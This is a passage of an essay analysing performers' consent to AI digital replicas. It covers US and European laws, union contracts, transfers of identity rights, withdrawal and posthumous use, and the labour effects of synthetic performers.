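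A company that uses a replica without permission would owe the performer at least $25,000 per work, or her losses plus its own profits if that is more. For a day performer on the union minimum, $25,000 is nearly 20 days' pay. A producer who expects her to refuse would have a stronger reason to ask than if he risked owing only her pay for the days he used. She would have to show that he knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. A court could also order him to stop using it.

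Online platforms would have to remove an unauthorized replica as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported file. They would not have to search for other replicas of the same person, so someone could make a slightly different clip and upload that instead. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

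### The free-speech objection

Studios have mixed interests in these laws because they license actors' likenesses but also make films about real people who would rather not be portrayed. In 2024 Ben Sheffner of the MPA warned a Senate subcommittee that a broad law on replicas could restrict films that the First Amendment protects. One of his examples was *Forrest Gump* (1994), which used digital effects to show Tom Hanks's character meeting President Kennedy and did not need permission from Kennedy's heirs.

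The objection is serious. If depicting someone requires consent, a politician, and later his grandchildren, can keep him out of an unflattering film. A small producer who can't afford a court case will cut the scene, even if he would win.

The bill's supporters answer that it excludes such uses. In announcing the 2026 version, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* points to exclusions based on the First Amendment, a new procedure for challenging removals, and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. In the bill itself, the exclusions cover:

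- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentary, historical or biographical depictions of a person as himself, even if partly fictional, unless they create the false impression that he took part
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses

None of these exclusions protects sexually explicit replicas.

The Kennedy scenes would probably qualify for the exclusion, since they show him as himself and few viewers would think he had met Forrest Gump. A film that cast his replica as a bus driver would have to count as satire or fit some other exclusion. That seems about right, because an actor could play the bus driver, and the film would not be telling a story about Kennedy.

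Hollywood now seems largely satisfied with the bill. S&P Global describes a coalition behind it that spans Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, so I would not take the MPA's 2024 warning as its current view. But people who post videos online have fewer lawyers than the studios, and I don't think the objection has been answered for them.

If a platform removes a comedian's parody after a complaint, the comedian can challenge the removal only by signing a statement by hand in front of a notary and accepting the jurisdiction of a US court. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, by which time a joke about the week's news will be stale, and it may choose not to restore the video. The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for each knowingly false complaint, which should deter some politicians and studios from filing them.

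### Denmark and Britain

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against digital replicas to copyright law. The draft would ban publishing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Performers would get a further right against imitations of their performances, and parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the law to take effect in 2026, but parliament may not have passed it. The proposal's main attraction is that it would protect everyone, whether or not their likeness is worth money. But because it mainly targets unlicensed use, it would help a performer who signed a vague licence much less than one who signed nothing.

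British performers are asking for something similar. On November 30, 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and others published an open letter calling on the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, to introduce "personality rights". Equity organized the letter, which has more than 6,000 signatories, according to Bryant (2026) in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

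John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, says in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that someone who clones an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's rights, but that those rights may belong to the studio that owns the performance. The actor would then have to rely on the studio to object, which doesn't help if the studio made the replica.

Equity's plan has two levels. Everyone could object to unauthorized replicas and false attribution, and the rights would cover mannerisms and movement as well as face and voice. Professional performers would also have a property right to license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. If a licence had to state a use and period to be valid, British law would regulate these contracts more strictly than California does. If "agreed uses and periods" only describes what performers may choose to negotiate,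 the "any purpose, forever" contract that Equity warned its members about in October would still be possible. The government has promised a consultation on replicas before the end of the year, but there is no bill yet that would settle this.

### Whose consent the statutes improve

The US rules on licences help different performers, and not always the ones who most need it.

| Performer | State laws such as AB 2602 | NO FAKES Act, if Congress passes it |
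|---|---|---|
| Narrator with no lawyer or union | Can escape a vague clause, even in some old contracts | Description, own signature and ten-year limit, for new licences |
| Actor with a lawyer but no union | Bound by a vague clause | Same protection as the narrator |
| Film actor under a union contract | Depends on the union's terms | Depends on the union's terms, but can sue over unlicensed use |
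| Child with no union contract | Same rules as an adult | Court approval, and an end at 18 |

The state laws help most with information and scope where there is no union contract, which is how many voice actors work. They give companies a reason to tell the narrator what they want, but she has to know about the law and be able to afford a dispute. The federal bill would extend the same protection to people with lawyers and add a time limit. It is also the only one of these measures that seriously addresses the problem of a parent consenting for a child.

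These measures do little to ensure that consent is voluntary. A producer who tells the day player "no scan, no job" complies with AB 2602 and would comply with the NO FAKES Act, as long as the clause is specific enough. Neither sets a minimum fee, gives her time to reconsider, or protects her from losing the part if she declines. A lawyer might get her a narrower clause, but at $1,283 a day she may not be able to afford one.

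## Transfer, withdrawal and death

An actor who licenses a digital replica of herself at 25 may live for another 60 years. In that time the producer may sell its film library or go bankrupt, and the actor may regret the licence. The replica can still be used for new performances after she dies. Even if her consent was valid when she signed, that does not settle how long it should bind her or who should be able to rely on it.

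### Who owns the replica

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that a film or television producer legally owns everything created from a performer's work on a picture, including her replica, but cannot use the replica, or authorize anyone else to use it, without her consent. In its answers to members' questions, SAG-AFTRA calls this consent requirement an exception to the producer's rights under copyright law, like the rule that producers must ask and pay before they reuse clips.

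The producer therefore holds the replica but can't use it without the performer's consent. She can't take it to another studio, and the union's answers mention no right to have it deleted. She can have a new one made, because the producer owns only its copy of her face.

Producers have a good reason to own footage, since it would be very hard to sell a film if every actor owned her own scenes. A stored replica is different because the producer can do little with it after the film is finished unless the actor agrees. It is worth keeping mainly because she will age. Nobody can repeat a scan of her at 25 when she is 60, and by then she may want it as much as the producer does. A right to a copy of the file would let her offer the younger replica to other studios, whereas now she and the producer can only deal with each other.

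### Selling the right itself

A transfer gives a performer's right over her identity to someone else, whereas a licence only makes an exception to that right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Rothman (2024) argued that federal law must never allow such transfers. Two draft bills at the time would have allowed them, but the current NO FAKES Act would not.

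Her example is Taylor Swift. Suppose Swift's first record label, Big Machine, had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness when she was starting out. The label could have generated songs she never wrote, had her replica endorse them in videos, and sent a hologram of her on tour. It could also have sued Swift for singing her own new songs in public, because the label would have owned her voice.

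A bad licence lets other people use a singer's voice, but she can normally keep using it too. After a transfer, she needs permission to use it herself. A transfer therefore goes well beyond consent in Manson's sense.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against the most extreme contract of this kind, in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill thought society should generally let adults run their own lives, but should not enforce this contract. He argued that we respect the man's choices for the sake of his freedom, which this choice would end, so the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". Nozick disagreed, and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

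A singer who sells the rights to her voice is not a slave, since she can still do other work. But Mill says his reasons apply well beyond slavery, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept smaller limits on their freedom. His argument is therefore stronger the more of a person's future a contract takes away. It applies much more strongly to the Swift contract, which takes away a career, than to permission for ten lines, which takes away almost nothing.

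Margaret Jane Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) is about things that people may give away but may not sell, which she calls market-inalienable. Radin argues that some things are so bound up with who a person is that treating them as goods with a price degrades our idea of a person. Her argument is a scholarly version of the seventh objection to replicas, that a person's identity should not be property for sale. But she recognizes that a ban can hurt people who have little else to sell, so she sometimes accepts "incomplete commodification", in which sales are legal under rules that protect the seller.

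Rothman compares selling one's voice and likeness with selling oneself into slavery, or selling one's vote, organs or baby. These comparisons don't all support the same rule. People may donate a kidney or give up a baby for adoption, so in those cases the law forbids payment rather than the transfer itself. Nobody may transfer a vote, whether or not they are paid. The Swift example is more like the vote, because she would have been just as badly off if she had given the label her voice for free. Mill's argument therefore supports Rothman's ban better than Radin's does. Radin's concern, if taken as a reason to ban all sales, would also count against paid licences, which Rothman accepts within limits.

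Rothman also cites *Goldman v. Simpson*, a California case from 2006. A civil jury had held O.J. Simpson liable for Ron Goldman's death, and Goldman's father sought Simpson's right of publicity as part of the unpaid damages. The court refused and compared such a transfer to "involuntary servitude". That comparison is a good reason to keep a performer's identity away from her creditors, but it doesn't show that she can't sell it willingly.

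### The freedom to make a bad deal

The studios reply that adults should be free to make their own contracts. A senator asked Sheffner, who represented the Motion Picture Association, whether only people with a lawyer or union should be able to license their likenesses. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner*, Sheffner (2024) said no, unless there were compelling reasons for such a limit. He noted that novelists can license film rights without a lawyer or union, and that people can sell a home, make a will, enlist in the military or adopt a child without a lawyer. He considered a replica licence a "much lower-stakes" decision.

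Sheffner was defending licences. His reasoning could also support permanent transfers, but his examples fit them badly. The law lets people make these decisions without lawyers, but it protects them in other ways. A person can change her will until she dies, soldiers enlist for a fixed number of years, and a court normally has to approve an adoption. The sale of a house is permanent, but it doesn't let the buyer make the seller appear to endorse a political candidate, as the transfer of a replica could.

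The stakes also vary widely. A replica that orders coffee in the background of a scene is a small matter, but giving someone permanent control of a singer's voice is at least as serious as selling a home. The person deciding may be young and have little bargaining power. Rothman (2024), in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights*, reports that the country singer Lainey Wilson told the same hearing she could not have insisted on keeping the rights to her voice or likeness when she started out.

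A ban on transfers would achieve little if companies could obtain a permanent, exclusive licence for every use. Such a licence would give the label nearly everything a transfer would, including a contractual right to stop Swift from singing elsewhere. Rothman therefore wants each licence to cover specific performances and the person to keep control over what her replica says and does. That is stricter than a simple time limit, such as the ten years in the NO FAKES Act.

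Time limits have a cost, because a company will pay less for ten years than for ever. Suppose that a replica will earn a company $1,000 a year and that the company discounts future income at 5% a year. The most it would pay for each licence is

permanent licence = $1,000 ÷ 0.05 = $20,000

ten-year licence = $1,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $7,722

The ten-year licence is worth about 39% as much. The performer keeps the other 61% and can sell it later. An actor who needs $20,000 now would be worse off under the limit. Radin worried about this harm to poorer sellers, but it seems acceptable in order to prevent people from selling the rights to their replicas for the rest of their lives at 18.

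### When the producer sells the replica

Film libraries often change owners, and they may now include replicas of living actors. SAG-AFTRA told members that under the 2023 contract, a company that bought a replica would need the performer's consent for any future use, just as the seller did. The union added that bankruptcy law is complex and might create exceptions. In its firmer guidance on small independent games, the union says that a company's assets "cannot be separated from the obligations that attach to them".

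A buyer that never signed the union's contract might argue that its replica rules don't bind it. Under the 2026 film and television contract, according to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer that transfers a replica remains responsible if the buyer breaks those rules. The producer is released only if the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility and the buyer promises in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably withhold its approval.

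Suppose a studio sells the hospital drama, along with the actor's replica, to a company that then uses the replica in a soap commercial without asking her. If the union has not approved the buyer, she can bring her claim against the studio. The studio has money and will want to keep hiring union actors, so it has a strong reason to choose its buyers carefully. The rule protects her less when the seller is a company set up to make a single film, because that company may have no money left to pay her.

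The rule also gives the performer herself no say over who stores her replica. An actor might trust a studio, but not a maker of political advertisements, with a scan of her body. The buyer couldn't lawfully use the replica without her consent, but it could keep the file. The union's approval depends on whether the buyer could pay damages rather than on whether she trusts the buyer.

A replica can also reach new users without a sale. Davis+Gilbert note that the 2025 video game contract lets a company use an independently created replica without asking the performer, provided she has authorized a third party, such as an AI licensing platform, to supply it. She keeps a veto if her contract with the platform lets her refuse any customer, as Michael Caine can in the ElevenLabs marketplace. If the contract lets the platform supply her voice to anyone, she may never hear about the games that use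 it.

### What withdrawing consent could mean

A performer can end a permission by sending one message, but undoing what a company has already done under that permission may be impossible. The cost depends on what already exists:

| What exists | What complete withdrawal would require | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
| A released film or game | Taking it off sale or replacing the scenes | Expensive, and people keep the copies they own |
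| A stored scan, or the numerical summary behind a quick voice clone | Deleting the file and its backups | Cheap, but hard for the performer to check |
| A voice model fine-tuned on her recordings | Deleting that model | Cheap, though the company loses what it spent on training |
| A general speech model trained on thousands of voices | Retraining it without her recordings | Usually very expensive |

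The general model is the hardest to change, but changing it would often do little to stop clones of her, since a system can make a quick clone even if it wasn't trained on her recordings. A system that was trained on them will not normally speak in her voice unless someone gives it a sample or a stored summary, though some systems have a built-in setting for each speaker they were trained on, which the company could disable. Deleting the summary and ending the permission would therefore give her most of what she wants, but would not resolve any objection she has to the training itself.

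Contracts that allow withdrawal usually stop new uses but let finished ones continue. Under the Replica Studios agreement, for example, voice actors must have a chance to opt out of "continued use in new works", as Anime News Network reported. SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025) includes a similar draft clause from the game companies' final offer of May 2025, concerning payment for unlimited dialogue. A company that did not renew after three years could not generate anything new but could keep using what it already had.

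### A promise that the performer can't break

Before digital replicas, nobody could make a performer perform after she changed her mind, and this was so obvious that contracts rarely needed to mention it. In the English case of *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, then accepted a better offer from Covent Garden. The court ordered her not to sing at Covent Garden but accepted that it could not make her sing for Lumley. Courts in Britain and the United States still generally refuse to order people to perform personal services, though a performer who breaks her contract may owe damages.

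With a replica, the producer no longer needs the performer's cooperation. Suppose an actor licenses her replica for a sex scene, then converts to a religion that forbids such work. If she had promised to play the scene herself, she could break that promise by refusing on the day and face a claim for damages. But if the producer already has her replica and her signature, he can make the scene even if she refuses.

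The producer may have relied on her promise, however. Mill argued that someone who encourages another person to build plans on her conduct acquires new obligations, which other considerations may override but which she can't ignore. The weight of the producer's reliance depends on how far he has got. If the actor withdraws before the producer has spent anything, he can rewrite the scene, but if he has already spent $20,000 on it and the film opens next week, she is asking him to bear a large loss because she changed her mind.

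One fair compromise would let a performer stop new uses of her replica at any time, provided she reimbursed the producer for reasonable expenses he could not recover. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule would protect her control of her likeness, and a liability rule would protect his investment. Finished scenes within the scope of her consent could remain in the film. The reimbursement requirement would also discourage her from waiting until the producer depended on her and then threatening to withdraw unless he raised her fee. He could refuse, knowing that she would have to cover those expenses.

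Only wealthy performers could afford to use this compromise. A day player who earned $5,132 can't pay $20,000. Capping what she owes at her fee would help, but the producer would then bear the rest. He could reduce that risk by finishing the scene soon after she consents, or by insuring against withdrawal. Danaher and Nyholm would probably want her right to be stronger still, since they hold that consent to a duplicate's continuing use is valid only if it can be withdrawn.

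### Withdrawal during a strike

The strike clause in the 2025 game contract is a collective form of withdrawal. According to TRT World, it lets performers stop companies from generating new material with their replicas, but Slator reports that it doesn't cover replicas already built into a game to speak live with players. An interim agreement that SAG-AFTRA had offered game companies was simpler. The union says it suspended all consent given under the agreement's replica clause "for the duration of any strike".

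The exception for live replicas protects players who have already bought the game and companies that can't easily replace a character's voice. Strikes don't normally remove finished films from cinemas either, but a finished film only repeats what the actors did before the strike, while a live replica keeps producing new lines. The AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, which led to a dispute with the union, was a live replica. If more games rely on live characters, the exception will cover more of the work that a strike is supposed to stop. A compromise would let existing characters keep talking but prohibit companies from giving them new storylines until the strike ends.

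The employers' May 2025 offer also required a performer to repay a proportionate share of what the company had paid for the affected material before her consent would be suspended. If a company had paid her four session fees for 1,200 lines and generated 900 of them before the strike, she would owe one fee for the remaining 300. That amount seems fair, since strikers normally lose their pay for work they don't do. Requiring repayment first seems less fair, because a performer who had spent the money could not stop the company from using her replica until she raised the amount she owed. Slator's and Frankfurt Kurnit's descriptions of the final contract don't mention repayment.

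### Consent after death

Under SAG-AFTRA's film and game contracts, a performer's consent to a replica remains valid after her death unless she limited it when she gave it. If the producer needs new consent, it must ask her authorized representative, usually her estate. If the producer can't identify or find a representative, the union may decide. SAG-AFTRA says it will first make sure the producer has tried every reasonable way of finding one.

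Members asked the union whether their consent should simply expire when they die. The union replied that the law offers little protection after death, especially in creative works such as films, and that the contract adds some protection. This is a good reason to make producers get somebody's permission after a performer dies, but not a reason to keep the performer's own earlier consent in force.

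There are good reasons to let a performer's consent continue after her death. An actor may die halfway through a film and may have wanted the producer to finish it. Some performers license a replica precisely so that their work can continue. But a living performer can complain about a scene or ask what a vague description means, whereas after her death somebody else has to notice when a use goes too far. Consent to one described film can reasonably survive the actor, since there is little left to misunderstand. The case is much weaker for a broad licence that she expected to supervise.

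All this assumes that the dead have claims that others should respect. Sheffner doubts that the law should recognize such claims. He accepts that replicas may threaten living performers' livelihoods, but says that their interest in earning a living ends at death. He also notes that American law has never let families sue for defamation of the dead.

Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of a person's interests survive her. If a man spends his life protecting his good name and someone destroys it the day after his funeral, Feinberg would say this harms the man he was. Most people already reason this way about wills and deathbed promises. A living actor may care just as much that her replica never advertises cigarettes after her death. The studios' free-speech objection is a good reason to protect biographies and satire, but it doesn't show that a producer should be free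 to cast a dead actor in a new role.

### The voice of Alain Dorval

Alain Dorval dubbed Sylvester Stallone into French for decades, including as Rocky and Rambo. Elmarhar (2026) recalls in *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* that French audiences recognized his voice immediately. Dorval died in February 2024. In January 2025, ElevenLabs announced that it had recreated his voice for the French version of Stallone's film *Armor*.

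His daughter, the French politician Aurore Bergé, then said publicly that she and her mother had agreed only to a trial, and that no one could use the result without their final approval.

By Bergé's account, the family's consent did not cover releasing the film with the cloned voice. Whether it covered the announcement is less clear. A company can publicize a trial, but families who agree to hear a test don't usually expect news reports about it that name the film. ElevenLabs could have avoided the problem by asking the family whether it could announce the test.

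It is harder to say what the family's consent could have achieved, even if it had covered everything. If consent is a waiver of one's own claims, Dorval's widow and daughter could waive theirs but not his. They could only judge what he would have wanted, much as a parent judges for a child. Dorval does not appear to have licensed a replica. He might have enjoyed one last film with Stallone, or seen the clone as a betrayal of the colleagues who could have taken over the role. The Kilmer family had much better evidence of his wishes, because the producers say Val Kilmer had agreed to play the same part. Stallone's permission would not have settled the matter either, because the clone copied Dorval's voice, not Stallone's.

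The American contracts would have given Dorval's family a similar veto, but only because he had apparently signed nothing. If he had signed a clause permitting his replica in *Armor* without limiting it, the producer would not have needed to ask his family.

### What people think about consent from the dead

In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), Masaki Iwasaki, a law professor in Seoul, tested how much a dead person's wishes matter to the public. Just over 200 American adults read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident. A company offered to recreate her for her family and friends as an android with her personality. One group read that she had consented to this, and another that she had opposed it. Iwasaki asked both groups whether recreating her was socially acceptable.

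When she had consented, 58% of respondents found the android acceptable, compared with 3% when she had refused. If each group had about 110 people, that is roughly 64 people against 3, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Even with her consent, about four in ten did not accept the android. When Iwasaki asked respondents about their own deaths, 59% did not want anyone to recreate them.

An android that lives among the bereaved is more disturbing than an actor's replica in a film, so people might be more willing to accept the film replica. The experiment also compares explicit consent with explicit refusal, whereas most people die without having expressed either. Opinion polls can't settle what is right, but the results suggest that very few people would approve of heirs who overrode a performer's refusal, however much the family needed the money.

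### Giving heirs the decision

The contracts don't clearly let a performer forbid the use of her replica after her death. Under the game companies' May 2025 offer, if a performer's consent "is no longer valid after death", the producer must ask her representative for consent. An actor who writes "this consent ends when I die" might think she has forbidden any later use, but she has only passed the decision to her heirs.

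Heirs have their own reasons to license a dead performer's likeness. California and some other states let them do so and keep the fee. Sheffner notes that in Tennessee the right can last forever, but that from ten years after the death it ends if nobody uses the likeness commercially for two years. A family there that turned down every offer could therefore lose the power to refuse later ones. Rothman warns that estate taxes may also push families to license, because they may owe tax on the value of a likeness they never meant to sell.

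Before he died in 2014, the comedian Robin Williams restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death through a trust, which binds the people who manage his rights. Few extras have an estate lawyer who could arrange this. SAG-AFTRA said in 2023 that it expected to create a system in which members could leave instructions for the union in case a producer asked it for consent. Such instructions would help when nobody could find a performer's family, but they would not bind a family that wanted to sell.

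## Effects on other performers and on audiences

Before he died in 2024, James Earl Jones, who voiced Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, gave Disney permission to preserve the voice with AI. In May 2025 the online game *Fortnite* added a Vader who could chat with players in a clone of that voice, and Jones's family supported the project. Few replicas have had clearer consent, but SAG-AFTRA filed a labour charge over this one within days.

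SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that Llama Productions, a subsidiary of *Fortnite*'s owner, Epic Games, used AI voices to replace work covered by the union, without giving notice or a chance to bargain. The union did not claim that anyone had wronged Jones. In a public statement, it welcomed the right of performers and their estates to control replicas, but said it had to protect the members who had previously matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games. Scott Lawrence and Matt Sloan, for example, have played Vader in several games.

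These actors are in a slightly awkward position, because they too were paid to sound like Jones. If he could decide who used his voice, it is hard to see how they could have a right to keep imitating it. But they did have a union, and US law generally requires an employer to bargain with the union before changing how its members' work is done. *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back Files ULP Over AI Darth Vader in Fortnite*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, therefore treats the dispute as one about process, not technology. Through bargaining, the actors might have won a fee or a limit on how much of Vader's dialogue the replica could take over.

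Epic does not seem to have answered the charge publicly. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and TweakTown's *Epic Games faces union complaint due to Fortnite's AI-powered Darth Vader* found no public response by the following day. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such charges, now lists the case as closed in its *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* but gives no reason. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) says the union withdrew the charge, but it relies on X posts that neither side had confirmed. A withdrawal is plausible because union members had ratified the new video game contract about three weeks earlier. If the posts are right, the board never decided whether the AI Vader had unlawfully replaced anyone's work.

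### Two actors and one job

A licence can leave other performers worse off even if nobody is deceived or threatened. It can also leave the performer who signs it worse off than if nobody could sign such licences.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good actors competing for a job worth 10. The producer prefers someone who will agree to a scan, and tosses a coin if both agree or both refuse. If the producer scans the actor he hires, Ana and Ben each lose 2 in later work, because producers will need fewer actors.

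| | Ben refuses the scan | Ben accepts the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses the scan | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana −2, Ben 8 |
| Ana accepts the scan | Ana 8, Ben −2 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

If both refuse, each has an even chance of earning 10, or 5 on average. If both accept, each still has that chance but also loses 2, which leaves an average of 3.

Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by accepting. If he refuses, she gets 8 instead of 5, and if he accepts, she gets 3 instead of −2. Ben's reasoning is the same, so both accept and get 3, although they would have got 5 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each actor's consent may be valid, and neither has misunderstood anything.

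Ana bears only half of the loss that her scan causes, and in a larger profession she would bear much less. Suppose that 100 actors compete for the job and share the total loss of 4 equally. Each can expect 0.1 if everyone refuses and 0.06 if everyone accepts. But an actor who accepts while the other 99 refuse gets 9.96, so each actor has a strong incentive to accept.

A pledge to refuse doesn't solve this problem, because if Ana learns that Ben will refuse, she gains 3 by accepting. A ballot like Equity's, in which almost everyone said they would refuse to be scanned, therefore needs to be backed by something more, such as loyalty or a binding agreement. The ballot would work better if scans were more harmful. If each scan cost each actor 6 instead of 2, Ana would get only 4 by accepting alone, and would prefer to refuse as long as she trusted Ben to refuse too.

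Collective terms can change the choice actors face. If the union wins a rule that producers may not favour actors who accept scans, Ana and Ben can both refuse and expect 5 each. The union could instead set a minimum fee of 4 for the scan. Each actor could then expect (10 + 4) ÷ 2 − 2 = 5, but the one who got the job would finish with 12 and the other with −2. Putting the 4 into a fund that pays each actor 2 would be fairer, because the winner would finish with 10 and the loser with nothing, as if there had been no scan.

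The fee has to be a minimum, because otherwise Ana could get the job by offering to be scanned for 3. It would also discourage pointless scans, since a producer would pay 4 only for a scan worth at least that much to him. Cost parity addresses the later losses instead, because producers have less reason to replace actors if using a replica costs as much in wages as hiring them.

### How much work replicas have taken

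The loss of 2 is an invented figure, and the actual loss may be close to zero in some parts of the business. When a film producer uses a replica for three extra days on the same picture, it mostly replaces the depicted actor's own work. To use it in another film, the producer must get her consent again and pay her again. Her stand-in and the crew may lose those three days of work, but actors elsewhere in the industry don't lose parts to the replica.

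The two-actor example fits voice work better. A narrator can record only one book at a time, but her clone can read hundreds at once, so a few popular voices could take work from many people. Live characters in games can also speak in many places at once. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that in April 2026 Epic introduced a feature called Conversations, which builds on the AI Vader's technology. People who make their own *Fortnite* games can use it to add characters that talk with players, using speech from ElevenLabs.

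The number of jobs lost to this is much harder to estimate. Most amateur game makers would never have hired an actor, so their talking characters may replace silence or text on a screen. In May 2025 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, offered publishers more than 100 AI voices. Some of the resulting audiobooks would otherwise have had a human narrator, but many would not have been made.

Most of the direct evidence is individual cases and fears. The game actor lost a session she would normally have been paid for because her own clone recorded her pick-ups. Boris Rehlinger, who dubs Ben Affleck and Joaquin Phoenix into French, told Reuters in July 2025 that he felt threatened by AI, although it had not yet replaced his voice. The risk taxonomy by Sharma and colleagues includes harms to labour but does not estimate lost jobs.

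Two studio sources told TheWrap in 2026 that the major studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The sources had a bargaining interest in saying so, since they were explaining why the studios had refused to pay for such use. But if synthetic performers had already replaced many union actors, the union would presumably have had examples to cite. American actors clearly have less work than they did a few years ago, but studios are also making fewer productions, and employment statistics don't record why a producer didn't hire an actor.

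The evidence supports the claim that replicas have taken some tasks from performers, especially in voice work, but it gives no reliable total. It only weakly supports the claim that licences have already made performers as a group worse off. This should give performers little reassurance, because a union that waits for good statistics will be bargaining after the jobs have gone.

### Losing to a cheaper method

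Even if other performers' losses are large, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged them. Cheaper methods often put people out of work. Film soundtracks ended the careers of many musicians who had accompanied silent films, and few people now think the studios should have asked those musicians' permission to add sound.

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, but that society recognizes no right, legal or moral, "in the disappointed competitors" to be spared it. He makes an exception for success through fraud, treachery or force. If Lehrman's account of how Lovo got his voice is true, then on this view a narrator who loses a job to Lovo's "Kyle Snow" has a better complaint than one who loses it to a properly licensed clone.

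I think Mill's reply succeeds against the claim that a licence wrongs every actor who loses work because of it. Ana doesn't need Ben's permission to take a job, and it would be strange if she needed his permission to be scanned. But the reply doesn't refute two other complaints.

An actor who loses a part to an AI system may have helped to train it without agreeing or being paid, whereas the machines that replaced musicians in silent cinemas did not rely on those musicians' playing. The actor can object to this without claiming a right to be free from competition. The objection still holds if the performer whom the system later imitates has consented.

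The other is about who should bear the losses from a change that benefits nearly everyone else. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because radio stations and dance halls were using records in place of live bands. Over about the next two years, the major record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts. These agreements didn't require anyone to accept that a record wronged the musicians it replaced, because the industry could afford to share the gains and the musicians could stop it from making new records until it did.

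### Performers whom nobody has to ask

SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for something similar in 2026. The proposal, known as the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, would require a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role. According to TheWrap, the idea was a nonstarter for the studios, which are reluctant to accept contract terms for technology they have not yet used.

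The contract instead sets a test for casting synthetic performers. The Association of Talent Agents reports that producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declare that they have no plans to cast a synthetic as a human character in place of an actor unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The 2023 contract already required notice and bargaining but had no such test.

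The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually defend synthetics by pointing to things no human could do, such as a stunt too dangerous even for a stunt performer. Another defence is that the character is synthetic. It is harder to say whether saving money counts. The value has to be to the motion picture, so a smaller wage bill should not be enough. But a producer could reply that the savings paid for a better battle scene, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether the synthetic added that value or only the money did.

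The contract also requires comparing the synthetic performer with a digital replica. This rules out many of the easy cases for using a synthetic performer, such as a fall off a cliff, because a replica can perform the fall too, and the person it depicts is asked for consent and paid. The requirement does less for other actors, since a stunt performer still loses the job if the producer licenses a replica of a star for the fall.

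The definition also has a gap, because it covers only synthetics that are not "voiced by a natural person". Under a literal reading, a producer could generate a character's face and body, hire an actor only for the voice, and avoid the test. The actor would get some work, but less than an on-camera role would provide.

Some invented figures show how the test differs from the tax. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic costs $10,000. Under the Tilly tax, the synthetic would always cost $60,000. Under the test, a producer who uses it anyway may lose in arbitration and owe damages. If q is the chance of losing and D is the damages, the expected cost is

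$10,000 + q × D

If damages equal the actor's pay, the synthetic performer is cheaper unless the chance of losing is more than 80%. If damages are $100,000, a 40% chance is enough to remove the saving. The size of the damages therefore matters a great deal. According to the summary, damages under the new contract "will not necessarily be limited" to what a human would have earned, so they may be higher, but this isn't guaranteed. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the uncertainty will deter producers. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule.

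The tax would have been more predictable, but it would have let any producer with enough money use as many synthetic performers as they liked. The test gives the union grounds to object to the synthetic performer itself. Neither requires anyone's consent the way a replica does. The union bargains for people who might have been hired, none of whom can claim that the part was theirs.

### Licensing performances for training

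Performers whose performances were used to train synthetics have the strongest individual complaint about them, but the contract gives these performers very little. The producer only has to notify the union of some training licences and discuss them if asked. The discussion may cover payment, "if any", so the producer can meet this requirement without paying anything.

Even this duty covers only systems that are public-facing and commercially available, so it apparently doesn't apply to a studio that trains its own system. In 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film and television library, customized for Lionsgate's own use. The duty would probably not cover the same deal if a studio made it under the new contract.

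According to the summary, the duty arises when a producer "grants a license", so notice may also come too late to change the terms. Confidentiality agreements may prevent the union from telling members which of their films are involved. An actor could therefore give careful, limited consent to a replica in 2026, and her whole performance in the same film could still be used to train a system that makes synthetics without her ever finding out.

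The studios can reply that training on thousands of performances resembles Calabresi and Melamed's park example, where giving everyone a veto might block a deal that most would welcome. That argument supports paying every performer a set rate without asking each of them, but it doesn't support a rule that pays the producer and entitles performers only to a meeting.

### Whether replica rights make synthetics more attractive

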